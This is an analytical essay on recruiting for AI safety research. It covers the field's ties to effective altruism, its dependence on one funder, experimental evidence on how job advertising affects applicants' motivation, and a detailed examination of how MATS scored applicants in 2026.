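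It isn't clear that the campaign has hurt AI safety. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and suggests that worry has grown since the attacks began. A single poll can't establish a trend, and the hacking by AI agents that summer is a more likely cause of any increase. But the poll does show that most Americans could take the danger seriously while their government ridiculed the movement best known for warning about it.

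Other critics dislike EA for different reasons. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified their wealth and power. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants stronger action against AI and thinks the movement has grown too close to the companies building it. An AI safety group that drops the EA name could still face this criticism if its members go on to work at Anthropic or OpenAI.

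### Damage in the other direction

A scandal in EA threatened AI safety's reputation in 2022, and in 2026 AI safety's warnings brought political attacks on EA, including its work on malaria. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, as saying it would be "false to say EA is AI safety". Robinson said that AI now gets the most emphasis, but that global health has received much more money for many years. The attacks strengthen MacAskill's case for separate movements, because a malaria charity has nothing to gain from a fight over AI regulation.

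By separating from EA, AI safety would also give up whatever credit the movement has earned. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped inspire the movement, answered the administration in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026). His defence is mostly about global poverty. He writes that donors using GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to programmes expected to save more than 340,000 lives. He also points out that effective altruists were warning about AI a decade ago, and cites The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with the movement support it.

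Robinson told eNCA that EA was "on an up right now", and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York. But Robinson's job is to promote EA, and conference attendance doesn't show what people put off by EA think of it now. Still, if the movement's reputation is recovering, or if the attacks make it more popular with Trump's opponents, AI safety groups may have less to gain from separating themselves from EA than they did in 2023.

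### One funder behind many names

Separation has done least to cut financial ties to EA. MATS, BlueDot and Kairos have different names, staff and methods, but all three receive money from Coefficient Giving. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, has been one of EA's largest donors. Coefficient Giving has also changed its name, but that hasn't obscured the connection, which Scribner explained to readers in half a sentence.

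Dependence on one funder is a financial risk for AI safety as well as a reputational one. If Coefficient Giving ran into a scandal, lost its main donor or changed its priorities, student groups, courses and fellowships could all lose funding at the same time. This happened on a smaller scale when FTX collapsed, and Open Philanthropy funded some of the people who had lost their grants. Coefficient Giving is the largest private funder of AI safety field-building, so it is less clear who would do the same for its grantees.

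Other sources of money also have problems. An AI company that pays for safety fellowships will attract the same criticism that Williams makes of EA. Governments can change their policy after an election, as the campaign of September 2026 suggests. Taking money from several kinds of funder would at least prevent any single failure from closing most of the programmes.

### Leaving EA out and hiding it

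A recruiter who doesn't mention EA isn't necessarily being dishonest, just as a climate science course needn't begin with the history of the environmental movement. Students can judge the arguments that AI is dangerous without knowing that Oxford philosophers made some of them first, because the arguments depend on how AI systems behave. Many people also entered the field for reasons other than EA. Jeyapragasan guesses that impartial concern for everyone, including future people, is not the main motive for a large portion, and maybe most, of those working full time on existential risk from AI. Telling students that they were joining an EA project would mislead them about why many of their future colleagues do this work.

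One reason to tell recruits more about EA is how much they commit. Someone who changes career, moves to Berkeley and spends two years on a research agenda has an interest in knowing who funds it and how those funders decide what to support. They may come across EA later anyway, in a job interview that tests for familiarity with its vocabulary or at a conference their mentor recommends, and may then reasonably wonder what else they weren't told.

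*AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* contains an example that could support either side. Community builders, Jeyapragasan notes, often want to spend money in ways that look odd for a charity, such as paying student organisers, renting offices and holding workshops at large venues. Jeyapragasan says such spending is more acceptable when a group doesn't do it in the name of altruism, "even if the group has similar motivations to EA groups". One can see this as harmless, since people don't expect a computing club to be as frugal as a famine charity. But the money still comes from a philanthropic donor who could have given it to a famine charity, and dropping the altruistic label mostly makes people less likely to ask about the spending.

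A reasonable test is whether recruits would have decided differently had they known the omitted fact, or would feel tricked on learning it. An eight-week machine learning course that leaves out population ethics passes easily, as does a poster that names only the subject. An organiser who pretends not to know much about EA when asked directly fails. A harder case is a group that invites everyone but quietly picks the students who seem most sympathetic to EA for retreats and introductions. Each invitation may be honest, but the members don't know how the group is choosing between them.

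The same disagreement comes up over people who call themselves "EA-adjacent", usually meaning that they share some of the movement's ideas, or work with its members, without belonging to it. The description is often accurate. EA has no official leader, and as a Canadian nonprofit worker told eNCA, it is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Neel Nanda, for instance, came to AI safety partly through EA's institutions but isn't a longtermist. Someone like him can reasonably refuse a label that people associate with a whole set of beliefs.

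People can also use the phrase to avoid an awkward question. Someone who has taken EA grants, attended EA conferences for years and found a job through EA members is closely connected to the movement, whatever they call themselves. Talking about their identity doesn't answer a question about those connections. Anthropic's leaders may be sincere in rejecting the label, but their denials were about their beliefs and didn't address their connections, which were the subject of the White House memo.

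Facts would be more informative than the label "adjacent." A fellow could say, "I took a course that Open Philanthropy paid for, I go to EA conferences sometimes, and I'm not a longtermist." This takes no longer than explaining the label, and it would leave a hostile reporter much less to uncover.

### What disclosure would look like

A student group could put most of what a recruit needs to know on one web page. There it would name its main funders, explain any ties they have to EA, list its organisers' other roles, and state whether it recommends EA events or passes members' names to other organisations. If applicants' views affect who gets a place, the group would also state which views and why. MATS already does some of this by stating its goal to applicants.

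The poster doesn't need any of it. A facilitator could spend two minutes on it at the first session and give the web address to anyone who wants more. A paid fellowship should probably explain it before people accept a place, because they may be leaving a job to take it.

Openness does give critics material. Two of the organisations Wang investigated, Encode AI and the Forecasting Research Institute, publish their funders' names, and Wang used both lists. But Wang also used LinkedIn profiles, old forum accounts and records of political donations, which those organisations couldn't have hidden. Keeping quiet therefore offers little protection from a determined critic, and mainly keeps the information from recruits.

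Disclosure would probably not deter many recruits either. By the earlier estimate, it would put off two or three students in a hundred, though that estimate uses attitudes from before the 2026 attacks and the number may have risen since. These students would include the people most likely to object if they found out a year later.

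## Whether people recruited without the philosophy are less committed

A fellowship that advertises pay, prestige or interesting technical problems will attract more people who want those things. These people may leave AI safety if another employer later offers more of the same, or they may stay and drift towards whatever work brings the most recognition. Someone who joined out of moral conviction, the worry goes, has a reason to stay that a better job offer doesn't remove.

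The worry about commitment applies much more to some pitches than to others. A pitch can leave out longtermism and still appeal to altruism, since someone who wants to stop AI from killing people alive today is also acting on a moral concern. That pitch is therefore less worrying than an advertisement about salaries, or a pitch like the Harvard and MIT groups' early one, which led with how interesting the technical problem was.

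A pitch based on fear for oneself is less reliable, because one career barely changes the worker's own risk of death, and a recruit who cares only about surviving has little reason to stay. Jeyapragasan made a similar point in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, suggesting that people without much altruism might notice how little they can personally change and turn to something else. Jeyapragasan also wondered whether ethical commitment matters more for lasting career changes than alarm or amazement at what AI can do. But the students most involved in the AI safety groups seemed to Jeyapragasan, who had low confidence in this impression, to be asking how to reduce the risk as much as possible, not which problem was the most stimulating.

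### Selection and formation

A programme can get committed people by attracting and admitting those who are already committed, or by making people more committed after they arrive. The older route through EA did some of both. Students who disliked the philosophy stopped coming, and those who stayed spent years among friends who took it seriously.

If commitment depends mostly on who joins, a programme that changes its pitch may recruit less committed people and be unable to make up the difference later. But if people develop most of their commitment during the programme, it can recruit them by advertising the stipend and build their commitment after they join.

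The little evidence from AI safety favours selection. The British Columbia course barely changed students' plans, and nearly all the members whom Georgia Tech's organisers expected to stay had shown an interest early. MATS has chosen to work mainly with people who are already interested. Kidd says it emphasises speeding up their progress over converting others because producing a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, and newcomers often need an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors.

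### The argument about MATS fellows

In late 2025 Kidd published *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post arguing that the field gives too little credit to people who start organisations and bring others in. Much of the discussion was about the people MATS was recruiting. A critic who hires for Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, wrote that the typical fellow had got worse over several rounds. The critic said that by the end of the programme half of them couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, and that they lost interest when anyone brought up strategy.

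Kidd replied that this didn't match his experience. He did think that, over the previous three years, fellows had shifted much of their time from reading about strategy to machine-learning experiments, and he approved. Mentors increasingly wanted people who could carry out research. Kidd said that even the technical mentors the critic respected mostly seemed to think people could learn on the job which research was worth doing. MATS had repeatedly tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but fellows preferred its research seminars.

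The critic agreed that people can often learn this kind of judgement at work, but felt "very doomy" about recruits who lacked a deep concern about existential risk. The critic also doubted that mentors could pass on a sense of the field's priorities, because many good researchers don't know what the field needs most.

A researcher who mentors at MATS disagreed with both of them. This mentor wasn't convinced that technical researchers should be selected for their concern about existential risk, and preferred people who badly want to understand how intelligence works. The two traits sometimes go together. The mentor found most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session shallow. During a 2017 internship, the mentor had mostly sat and thought about AI safety, producing only a few blog posts, and believed this had encouraged deeper thinking later. But a project that employers can easily recognise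 does more for a fellow's career than working this way. For the latest round, the mentor picked people who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without feeling they had to produce something.

This kind of curiosity might help a researcher resist easy, publishable projects, but it is less help in resisting a job at a company building more powerful AI, where they can study intelligence with more computers and better pay.

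The critic replied that the remark about deep concern was about whom to hire at Lightcone, and that they felt much less strongly about the field as a whole.

None of the three offered much evidence about motives. The critic relied on conversations with fellows, and the mentor on a quick look at their posters. Kidd cited mentors' preferences and measures of technical ability, which could all improve even if fellows became less concerned about the danger. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth rounds of MATS gave the most useful testimony. They found the critic's claim "sadly somewhat true" because they had met fellows in the eighth round who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but they believed that most fellows were very concerned. In an informal poll, a significant minority appeared to have preordered Yudkowsky's new book. So "half" is probably an exaggeration,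 though MATS does seem to have admitted some people who weren't worried about the danger it exists to prevent. It now asks applicants how they rank the risks.

If concern among fellows has fallen, the pitch may not be the main reason. Another commenter pointed out that the early rounds could draw on people who had wanted to work on AI safety for years. Most of them had applied by 2025, so later rounds would have had fewer of them even if MATS had never changed its advertising.

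Growth also makes it harder to pass on a field's knowledge and culture. One commenter worried that if a field expands too quickly, newcomers have to teach others before they have had time to learn these themselves. If nobody leaves, people in their first year make up a fifth of a field that grows by 25% a year and half of one that doubles. Incentives within a programme can also discourage this learning. A commenter suggested that fellows skipped strategy discussions because they were competing for the funded extension, although Kidd replied that three quarters of the latest group had received it.

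In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd defends growing the field even if outreach brings in many weak candidates. He argues that grantmakers and programmes such as MATS can keep their standards high, and that a larger field may achieve more even if the average researcher is worse. This defence assumes that strict selection can still find committed people in a pool that contains fewer of them.

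### Three experiments with other public-interest jobs

Economists have tested a version of this assumption by randomly varying how employers advertise jobs that serve the public. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, worked with Zambia's government when it created a new post for rural health workers. Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, studied village health promoters that the charity BRAC recruited in Uganda. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied community development agents in poor parts of Mexico.

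| | Zambia | Uganda | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employer varied | Posters about career prospects or about serving the community | Leaflets giving the highest, average or lowest earnings of existing workers | A monthly wage of 5,000 or 3,750 pesos |
| Effect of more pay or better prospects on who applied | Abler people, perhaps a little less public-spirited | More people, fewer of them public-spirited | More people, who were abler and at least as public-spirited |
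| After hiring | 29% more household visits, and no more quitting | 14 percentage points more quitting over two years | Not studied |

The Zambian experiment separates whom a job attracts from how the job changes them unusually well. Recruitment posters in half of the 48 districts presented the job as a way to "boost your career", and those in the other half presented it as a way to serve the community. Everyone hired then trained together for a year and learned about the same promotion prospects, so any later difference in their work should come from who had applied, not from what the job offered them.

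Ashraf and colleagues measured prosocial motivation by asking 1,585 applicants whether they expected to stay in their community and how far they saw its interests as their own. The average score was 2.34 where recruitment posters stressed careers and 2.51 where they stressed service, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among the applicants local panels chose, the average was 2.55 in both groups. If the panels had chosen at random, the career group would typically have scored 2.46 and the service group 2.54.

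The career recruits also organised about twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at health centres and about a quarter fewer young children were underweight, though the weight estimate is less certain.

Ashraf and colleagues explain the result by what applicants could earn elsewhere. In a made-up example, pay and prospects in the health post are worth $300 a month. Someone who could earn $500 elsewhere will apply only if helping the community is worth at least $200 a month to them, while someone who could earn $320 needs to value it at only $20. If better prospects raise the value of the post to $400, the person with the $320 alternative will apply without caring about the community at all, which lowers applicants' average concern for it. But the post also attracts people who could earn $600 and value helping at $200 or more. The most able applicants,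 who could earn the most elsewhere, are therefore still public-spirited, and an employer that hires only them does not end up with less committed staff.

The shared training changed how recruits described the job. Researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards naming the job's benefits. At the start, the career recruits put 38% more beans on career opportunities than the service recruits did. Nearly two years later the groups answered alike, mainly because the service recruits gave 27% more weight to careers than before and 15% less to serving the community.

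A year of identical training had brought the two groups' views of the job together, but it didn't close the gap in their work. Service recruits' visits fell from 167 in the first half-year to 60 in the third, and the career recruits stayed about 30 visits ahead throughout.

The evidence on whether ambitious recruits stay is weaker. About 18% of the workers had stopped reporting visits after a year, with no difference between the groups. But the ministry made workers wait two years before applying for higher posts, so the study ended before anyone could leave through promotion. By 2019, only five of the original 307 had applied for the training that promotion required, which suggests that few left that way. That figure doesn't show how many had left for other work.

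### When higher pay put off the people BRAC wanted

BRAC's promoters visit homes to give health advice and check on pregnant women, and they earn money by selling soap, oil and other goods. Their earnings varied widely, so Deserranno could truthfully give different women different earnings figures. *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs anti-poverty experiments, reports an average of two applicants per vacancy where leaflets gave the lowest figure and three where they gave the highest.

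The highest figure changed who applied. Women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply when they saw it, but women who had volunteered were 36% less likely to. A difference remained among the 301 women BRAC appointed. When Deserranno gave them a chance to donate privately to a public health charity, those recruited with the highest figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the lowest.

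Disappointment probably caused some of the extra quitting, since most promoters earned far less than the highest figure. But when Deserranno compared recruits with similar prosocial motivation, the difference in quitting shrank by 40%. Recruits who had volunteered in health care were 13 percentage points less likely to quit, and more motivated recruits also did better work. BRAC has since changed its recruiting to stress volunteering and play down earnings.

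A separate experiment with about 6,800 women showed why the leaflets had this effect. Of the women who saw the highest pay figure, 47% thought promoters did the job mainly for money rather than to improve health, compared with 40% of those who saw the lowest. The women had never heard of the job, so they used the pay to guess what it involved, and high earnings suggested a lot of selling. Deserranno expects higher pay for a familiar job to attract more people without driving away the public-spirited ones.

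The Mexican result fits this expectation. A wage one third higher brought 26% more applications, and the applicants had higher IQs and had earned more in earlier jobs. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, a higher wage lowers applicants' average motivation if ability and motivation are unrelated in the population, but it can raise both their ability and their motivation if abler people tend to be more motivated. The researchers measured motivation with a test that people took while applying, so applicants had a reason to sound public-spirited, and a slightly stronger one where the wage was higher.

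The Zambian panels also had more choice, interviewing nearly five people for each place, while BRAC had two or three applicants per vacancy. The higher figure in Uganda did not bring BRAC better-educated recruits who might have made up for the loss of motivation, perhaps because the women in these villages differed little in education.

Recruitment messages may also matter less than these experiments suggest. A later experiment on health services in Sierra Leone, *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, found that pay and community monitoring made a difference, while changes to recruitment had little effect.

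### What carries over to AI safety research

With about 17 applicants for each offer in summer 2026, MATS can be even more selective than the Zambian panels. This should support Kidd's case, provided the most capable applicants are also motivated.

Ashraf and colleagues explain the recruits' motivation by the fact that they turned down better-paid work. That probably holds for a programmer who leaves a technology company for a policy fellowship and then a modest salary at a think tank. It is much less clear for technical fellows, because the best-paid alternative for the most able of them is a job at an AI company, which the fellowship can help them get. They give up three months' higher pay at most, so applying shows little about what they care about. Low pay during a fellowship does little to deter careerists when the job at the end may pay several times as much, though Kidd once saw MATS's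 lower pay as a useful barrier to them.

Zambian officials could also count visits, and Ashraf and colleagues could weigh children. A health worker who wanted promotion had good reason to do things that helped people. In alignment research, it may take years to learn whether a result was useful, and sometimes nobody finds out. An ambitious fellow can do well by publishing papers that look relevant, much as the mentor at MATS complained. Motivation matters more when nobody can check the outcome, because it affects how people use their time and freedom. The reassuring result from Zambia therefore applies better to an engineer building monitoring software that others can test than to a theorist working on how to control systems that don't exist yet.

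The Ugandan experiment may be the better guide to how newcomers read an advertisement. A student who knows little about AI safety may take a high stipend and a list of famous employers to mean that the field is another branch of the AI industry. That could put off a public-spirited student, even if the work would suit them. Programmes can reduce this risk by saying plainly what the work is for, as MATS does.

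None of the experiments compared one moral reason with another. The Zambian service poster appealed to people's concern for their family and neighbours, so it is closer to the present-generation pitch than to an appeal to selfishness or pay. The experiments are evidence about advertising money and careers, and provide almost no evidence about whether leaving future generations out of the argument makes recruits less committed.

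### How committed EA recruits are

The comparison also depends on what EA recruits believe, and many aren't longtermists. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 375 people for *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, including about 250 who spent at least five hours a week on an EA cause. About 45% of the EA group disagreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 25% agreed. The respondents had expected far more of their group to agree.

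Commenting on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher with access to Rethink Priorities' larger surveys disputed its account of EA. Those larger surveys included more than 500 employees of EA organisations, who ranked AI risk and engineered pandemics above global poverty and animal welfare. The commenter described a movement divided into two camps, with the most involved people leaning towards the longtermist one. AE Studio had also asked how promising each cause was, while Rethink Priorities asked how to divide resources. On either account, someone who enters AI safety through EA may never have accepted the philosophy that is supposed to keep them in the field.

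AE Studio's separate survey of alignment researchers gives a hint of how long people stay. Co-author Cameron Berg reports that about 75% had been doing the work for more than a year and about 80% had funding for it. But the survey excludes people who have left the field, and the 75% depends heavily on how fast the field is growing. If the field grew by a third that year, 75% would mean that nobody had left. If it grew by 10%, the same figure would mean that about 17% had left. Berg's figures also don't separate people who came through EA from those who didn't.

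AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that the alignment researchers surveyed overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence and underestimated how much they valued work ethic and the ability to collaborate. Recruiters who share this misconception may put too much weight on olympiad medals and too little on signs that someone will persist.

There seems to be no published comparison of how long EA recruits and other recruits stay in AI safety. A commenter on Jeyapragasan's post thought people who join EA tend to devote much of their lives to it and stay long term. The commenter assumed someone had measured this, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure.

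Commitment that comes through a movement can also weaken when the movement does. After FTX collapsed, many members became less willing to associate with EA. People can leave EA and keep working on AI safety, but a researcher whose friends, funding and reasons for working all come from EA could lose several of them at once. Someone who learned about the danger from a computer science course is less exposed to this risk, but may also have fewer friends who would notice if they stopped working on it.

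Even if EA recruits stayed longer, this wouldn't show that philosophy was the reason. They might have joined earlier, made more friends in the field or had fewer offers from AI companies. A programme could get a better answer by randomly assigning different advertisements to different universities and checking two years later who still worked on safety. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in retention from 80% to 70%, it would need almost 300 recruits for each pitch, and more if students at the same university tend to make similar choices. At its current size, MATS would need more than a year and a half to recruit that many.

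## How fellowships test applicants' motives

Kidd's case for growing AI safety quickly assumes that fellowships can tell which applicants care about the danger. This is difficult because anyone who wants a place has a reason to sound worried. A fellowship can require sacrifices that deter people who don't care, or it can ask applicants about their motives and score the answers. MATS has tried both and has published unusually detailed data on the second approach.

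### Making the fellowship costly to join

In 2023 MATS discouraged casual applicants by paying less than an industry internship and requiring background reading. Kidd noted that the pay was still well above comparable academic salaries, and that MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp, had not required the reading. The application also required "earnest engagement with complex AI safety questions". *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* lists a lower stipend among the main changes for that round, though MATS may have cut it only to save money.

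A student who turns down a better-paid internship for MATS shows an interest that they couldn't fake in a written application, though that interest may be in the job that follows. But a student with savings can give up $10,000 over a summer, while someone with a child or a large debt may not be able to, however worried they are about AI. If a pay cut drove away 40 of 100 committed applicants and 80 of 100 who mainly wanted a career, the share of committed applicants would rise from half to three quarters. Staff who looked only at the remaining applicants would think the cut had worked, because they wouldn't see the 40 committed people it drove away.

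Required reading shuts out a different group, people who are new to AI safety. A member of a campus AI safety group has probably done the reading already, while a professor of computer security who recently became worried about AI may need weeks to finish it before applying. So the requirement partly measures how long someone has been involved in the AI safety community. This may help explain why MATS was struggling to attract senior researchers at the time.

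MATS has since lowered most of these barriers, and now describes prior AI safety experience as "helpful but not required". The first form is short, but later stages demand much more of people who do well on it. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a student who won a place for autumn 2026 estimates that the whole process took 35 to 40 hours. More than half of that went on 14 questions from nine groups of mentors. The student had about a week to answer them and take two tests, while doing a software internship. The student then had a few days to accept the offer, and had to leave a master's programme and cancel housing in another city.

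The student thinks roughly 24 hours would have been enough. Even so, someone with a full-time job and young children might care just as much about AI risk but send in worse essays.

### From application to offer in summer 2026

By summer 2026 MATS was relying much more on scoring. It reviewed all applications centrally for the first time, then published an unsigned analysis of how the process had worked, dated 10 May 2026.

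In the first stage, about 2,200 applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose the kinds of research that interested them. They also ranked the risks from AI, explained their top three, and reported what they had done in AI safety and for how long. A language model rejected those who clearly fell short.

In the second stage, language models scored the remaining applicants' skills. Most people had applied to the empirical track, which runs experiments on AI models and drew 1,683 applicants according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* For them, MATS combined the scores into one number:

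Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical execution score came from machine-learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant.

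Suppose an applicant scores 4 for research, 3.2 for technical execution and 3 for soft skills, on an invented scale from 0 to 5. If their experience is directly relevant, their composite score is 2.00 + 1.12 + 0.45 = 3.57. If it is distant, their research score falls to 2.4 and the composite to 2.77. Perfect soft skills would recover only 0.30 of the lost 0.80. An excellent physicist who has never worked on anything like AI safety is therefore at a large disadvantage, even though MATS no longer requires a course.

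In the third stage, the remaining candidates applied to specific mentors, who could interview them or set them tasks before ranking the ones they wanted.

MATS chose its composite weights by judgement, according to its *Are the composite weights right?*. When it calculated which weights would best have predicted mentors' choices, the weight for research skills rose to 0.57, the weight for soft skills fell to 0.05, and machine-learning engineering got no weight. The new weights predicted those choices only slightly better than the old ones.

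The formula does not include motivation, although MATS's website lists it among the primary requirements. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* describes a separate rubric for policy applicants that covered research skills, analytical communication and soft skills. In the previous round, human reviewers scored applicants directly for "AI safety motivation". The nearest equivalent in 2026 was a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference order.

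### What the risk-ranking score predicted

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested whether this score predicted which applicants at least one mentor would rank. It reports the results as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

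| Measure | AUC, all applicants | AUC, empirical applicants in the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Skill composite | 0.82 (empirical track only) | 0.68 |
| Risk-ranking score | 0.646 | 0.612 |
| Years of involvement in AI safety | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| Number of kinds of AI safety activity | 0.525 | 0.518 |

The risk-ranking score was only modestly better than chance at predicting which applicants mentors would rank. Mentors ranked 3.8% of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1% in the highest-scoring fifth, and the share rose steadily in between. The score accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who got ranked.

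MATS says the question is an effective screen that takes little effort, and recommends keeping it. It also cites a memo in which Chris Ackerman argues for filtering more aggressively on commitment to AI safety. Automatically rejecting the bottom fifth would have saved MATS from reviewing about 450 applications, but it would have lost about 17 of the 188 people whom mentors ranked. Rejecting the bottom two fifths would have lost about 40, or more than one in five.

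The score added little to what MATS already knew about applicants' skill. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding it to the composite raised the AUC for final-stage empirical applicants by 0.028. The 95% interval runs from −0.006 to 0.062, so the real gain could be zero or twice as large. No other measure clearly improved on the composite either. The most promising, the first half of a test of research judgement, added 0.051, but its interval also just included zero.

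MATS concludes that the risk question is useful mainly before the final stage. This seems too strong, because the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.646 to 0.612, and the two intervals overlap. Among final-stage applicants, the question predicted mentors' choices about as well as the coding test did (0.606).

The number of AI safety activities was close to useless. MATS suspects that this count barely distinguishes one serious project from several superficial ones. It also recorded only how many kinds of activity people ticked, so someone who had taken five courses could get the same number as someone who had taken one. A fault in the form swapped the follow-up questions about courses and research programmes, which made many of those details unreliable but didn't affect the count. Years of involvement did somewhat better than MATS's summary suggests, though only 1,235 people gave a usable answer.

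A contact in the field helped applicants much more than a list of activities. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the rest. MATS wants to show mentors this information about referees more prominently. A referee who has supervised an applicant's safety research may well know whether the applicant cares about it. But the change would also favour people who have already met the right researchers, much as the required reading did.

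The previous round gives little reason to rely on a reference from an AI safety organisation. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, fellows with such a referee received average mentor ratings of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the others. The reference did not help predict ratings once MATS accounted for its reviewers' scores, including the one for motivation. Having an academic AI referee was a worse predictor. Applicants with one were more likely to be ranked in 2026, but earlier fellows with one received lower ratings than those without.

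### What a high score might mean

All these AUCs measure how well scores predicted whom mentors chose. They don't measure whether high scorers worked harder, stayed in AI safety or turned down jobs making AI more powerful. Mentors mostly look for people who can do their research. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an account of an earlier round, describes mentors who seemed most interested in two research projects on the applicant's CV. The student who got in for autumn 2026 had one 25-minute interview, mostly a presentation on a research paper. Even a perfect measure of motives might not predict choices based mainly on research ability.

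Part of the relationship may also be circular. The language model that did the first screening used the form that contained the risk ranking. If the ranking affected its decisions, some people failed because of the answer that MATS later used to "predict" their failure.

Agreeing with a reference order of risks isn't the same as caring about the danger. A student who has spent two years in an AI safety group and mainly wants a prestigious job may know exactly which risks the field puts first. An official who has spent a career preparing for epidemics may care more than the student does, yet put engineered pandemics at the top and lose points if the reference order has them lower. Experts also disagree about which risks are most worrying.

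So the question measures beliefs more directly than motives. It probably screens out people interested only in present harms, but an applicant could get full marks without ever thinking about future generations.

Applicants can also ask a chatbot what to write. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* used Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 21.8% of applicants' explanations for their top three risks, and about half of the answers to questions for the technical governance track. Mentors ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose risk explanations Pangram flagged, and 9.7% of those whose explanations looked human-written. Using AI doesn't seem to have helped much, although weaker applicants may have been more likely to use it.

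Pangram makes mistakes, and MATS warns that it may wrongly flag people who write in a second language and use AI to tidy their English. Pangram also can't check the ranking, because a list of risks contains almost no prose. The analysis recommends a clearer policy on AI use. For its Residency, a longer programme for independent researchers, MATS lets applicants use AI but asks them to disclose how.

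MATS would learn more by comparing applicants' answers with how they behaved after they arrived. Its mentors do rate each fellow's "mission alignment", along with domain skill, research execution and knowledge of AI safety. But MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the four ratings mostly rise and fall together. In four successive groups, a single factor explained 60 to 69% of the variation, compared with about 25% if the ratings were unrelated and 100% if they were identical.

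MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which mentors impressed by a fellow's research also rate them highly on everything else. That is plausible, but the figures correspond to an average correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6 between any two ratings, so mentors may sometimes have noticed a brilliant fellow who didn't care about the mission. It's also possible that fellows who care more do better research, in which case the ratings would correlate even if mentors judged each quality accurately.

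Applications predicted these ratings poorly, explaining between 8% and 34% of the variation. Even these figures are inflated, because MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used up to about nine measures at once on three groups of only 55 to 67 people. With so few people, random numbers would typically explain between 9% and 17%. For the last two groups, the measures included the old motivation score. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports that this score and three others explained 16% and 18% of the variation in those groups without the remaining measures.

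Motives may still matter despite these weak results. MATS could only rate people it had admitted, and if it had already rejected most applicants who didn't care, the fellows' motivation would vary too little to predict much.

The summer 2026 fellows had just started when the analysis came out, so nobody could compare their risk-ranking scores with their mentors' ratings. MATS doesn't seem to have published the comparison since. It is unclear whether MATS kept the question. MATS tells applicants for winter 2027 to expect two long written answers and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, but doesn't mention ranking risks.

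MATS could still learn from the low scorers it admitted. Mentors ranked about 17 people from the bottom fifth and 64 from the top fifth. If two thirds of each group received offers, as was true of ranked applicants overall, MATS offered places to about 11 low scorers and 43 high scorers. In two years it could check how many from each group still work on safety. With about 11 people in the low-scoring group, it could detect only a very large difference, but a few more rounds would give a clearer answer.

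### What other programmes ask

Other fellowships have published much less about how they judge motives. According to Larkin, most programmes on the map say that applicants need no PhD or earlier machine-learning publications, which doesn't explain how they choose among applicants. SPAR's *Advice for applying* tells people to pick projects that match their skills, because mentors often want something specific, such as economics or experience with a particular programming language. One SPAR project attracted 249 applications in autumn 2025. A mentor with that many applications will probably sort them by skill before considering applicants' motives.

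Programmes can also ask people to rule themselves out. MATS advised potential applicants to reconsider if they mainly wanted an academic credential or a line on their CV, and said it was good that some very capable people decide the programme isn't for them. Such advice is easy to give and may save some people from an unhappy three months, but it won't stop someone who is determined to have the programme on their CV.

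The MATS Residency asks more searching questions. Applicants must explain how their planned work would reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Those who want to start a new research programme or organisation must also say what evidence would make them revise or stop the project. This is harder to answer with enthusiasm alone, and it gives reviewers a specific answer to refer back to later.

MATS also asks what applicants would do if they didn't get a place in the Residency. Someone who would carry on with the same research unpaid is clearly committed, but MATS's money would change relatively little about what they do. Someone who would otherwise take a job making AI more powerful looks less committed, but paying them to do safety research might make a much bigger difference. Applicants who want to give the winning answer have to guess whether reviewers care more about commitment or about the difference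 the money would make.

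## Hiring for shared values or for professional skill

Employers have as much trouble judging motives as fellowships do, but the judgment matters more for employers because an employee may stay for years, choose projects and hire other people, while a fellow leaves after a few months. An AI safety organisation can make a value-aligned hire, choosing someone partly because they share its goals, or a professional hire, choosing someone for skill and experience regardless of their views on AI risk or EA.

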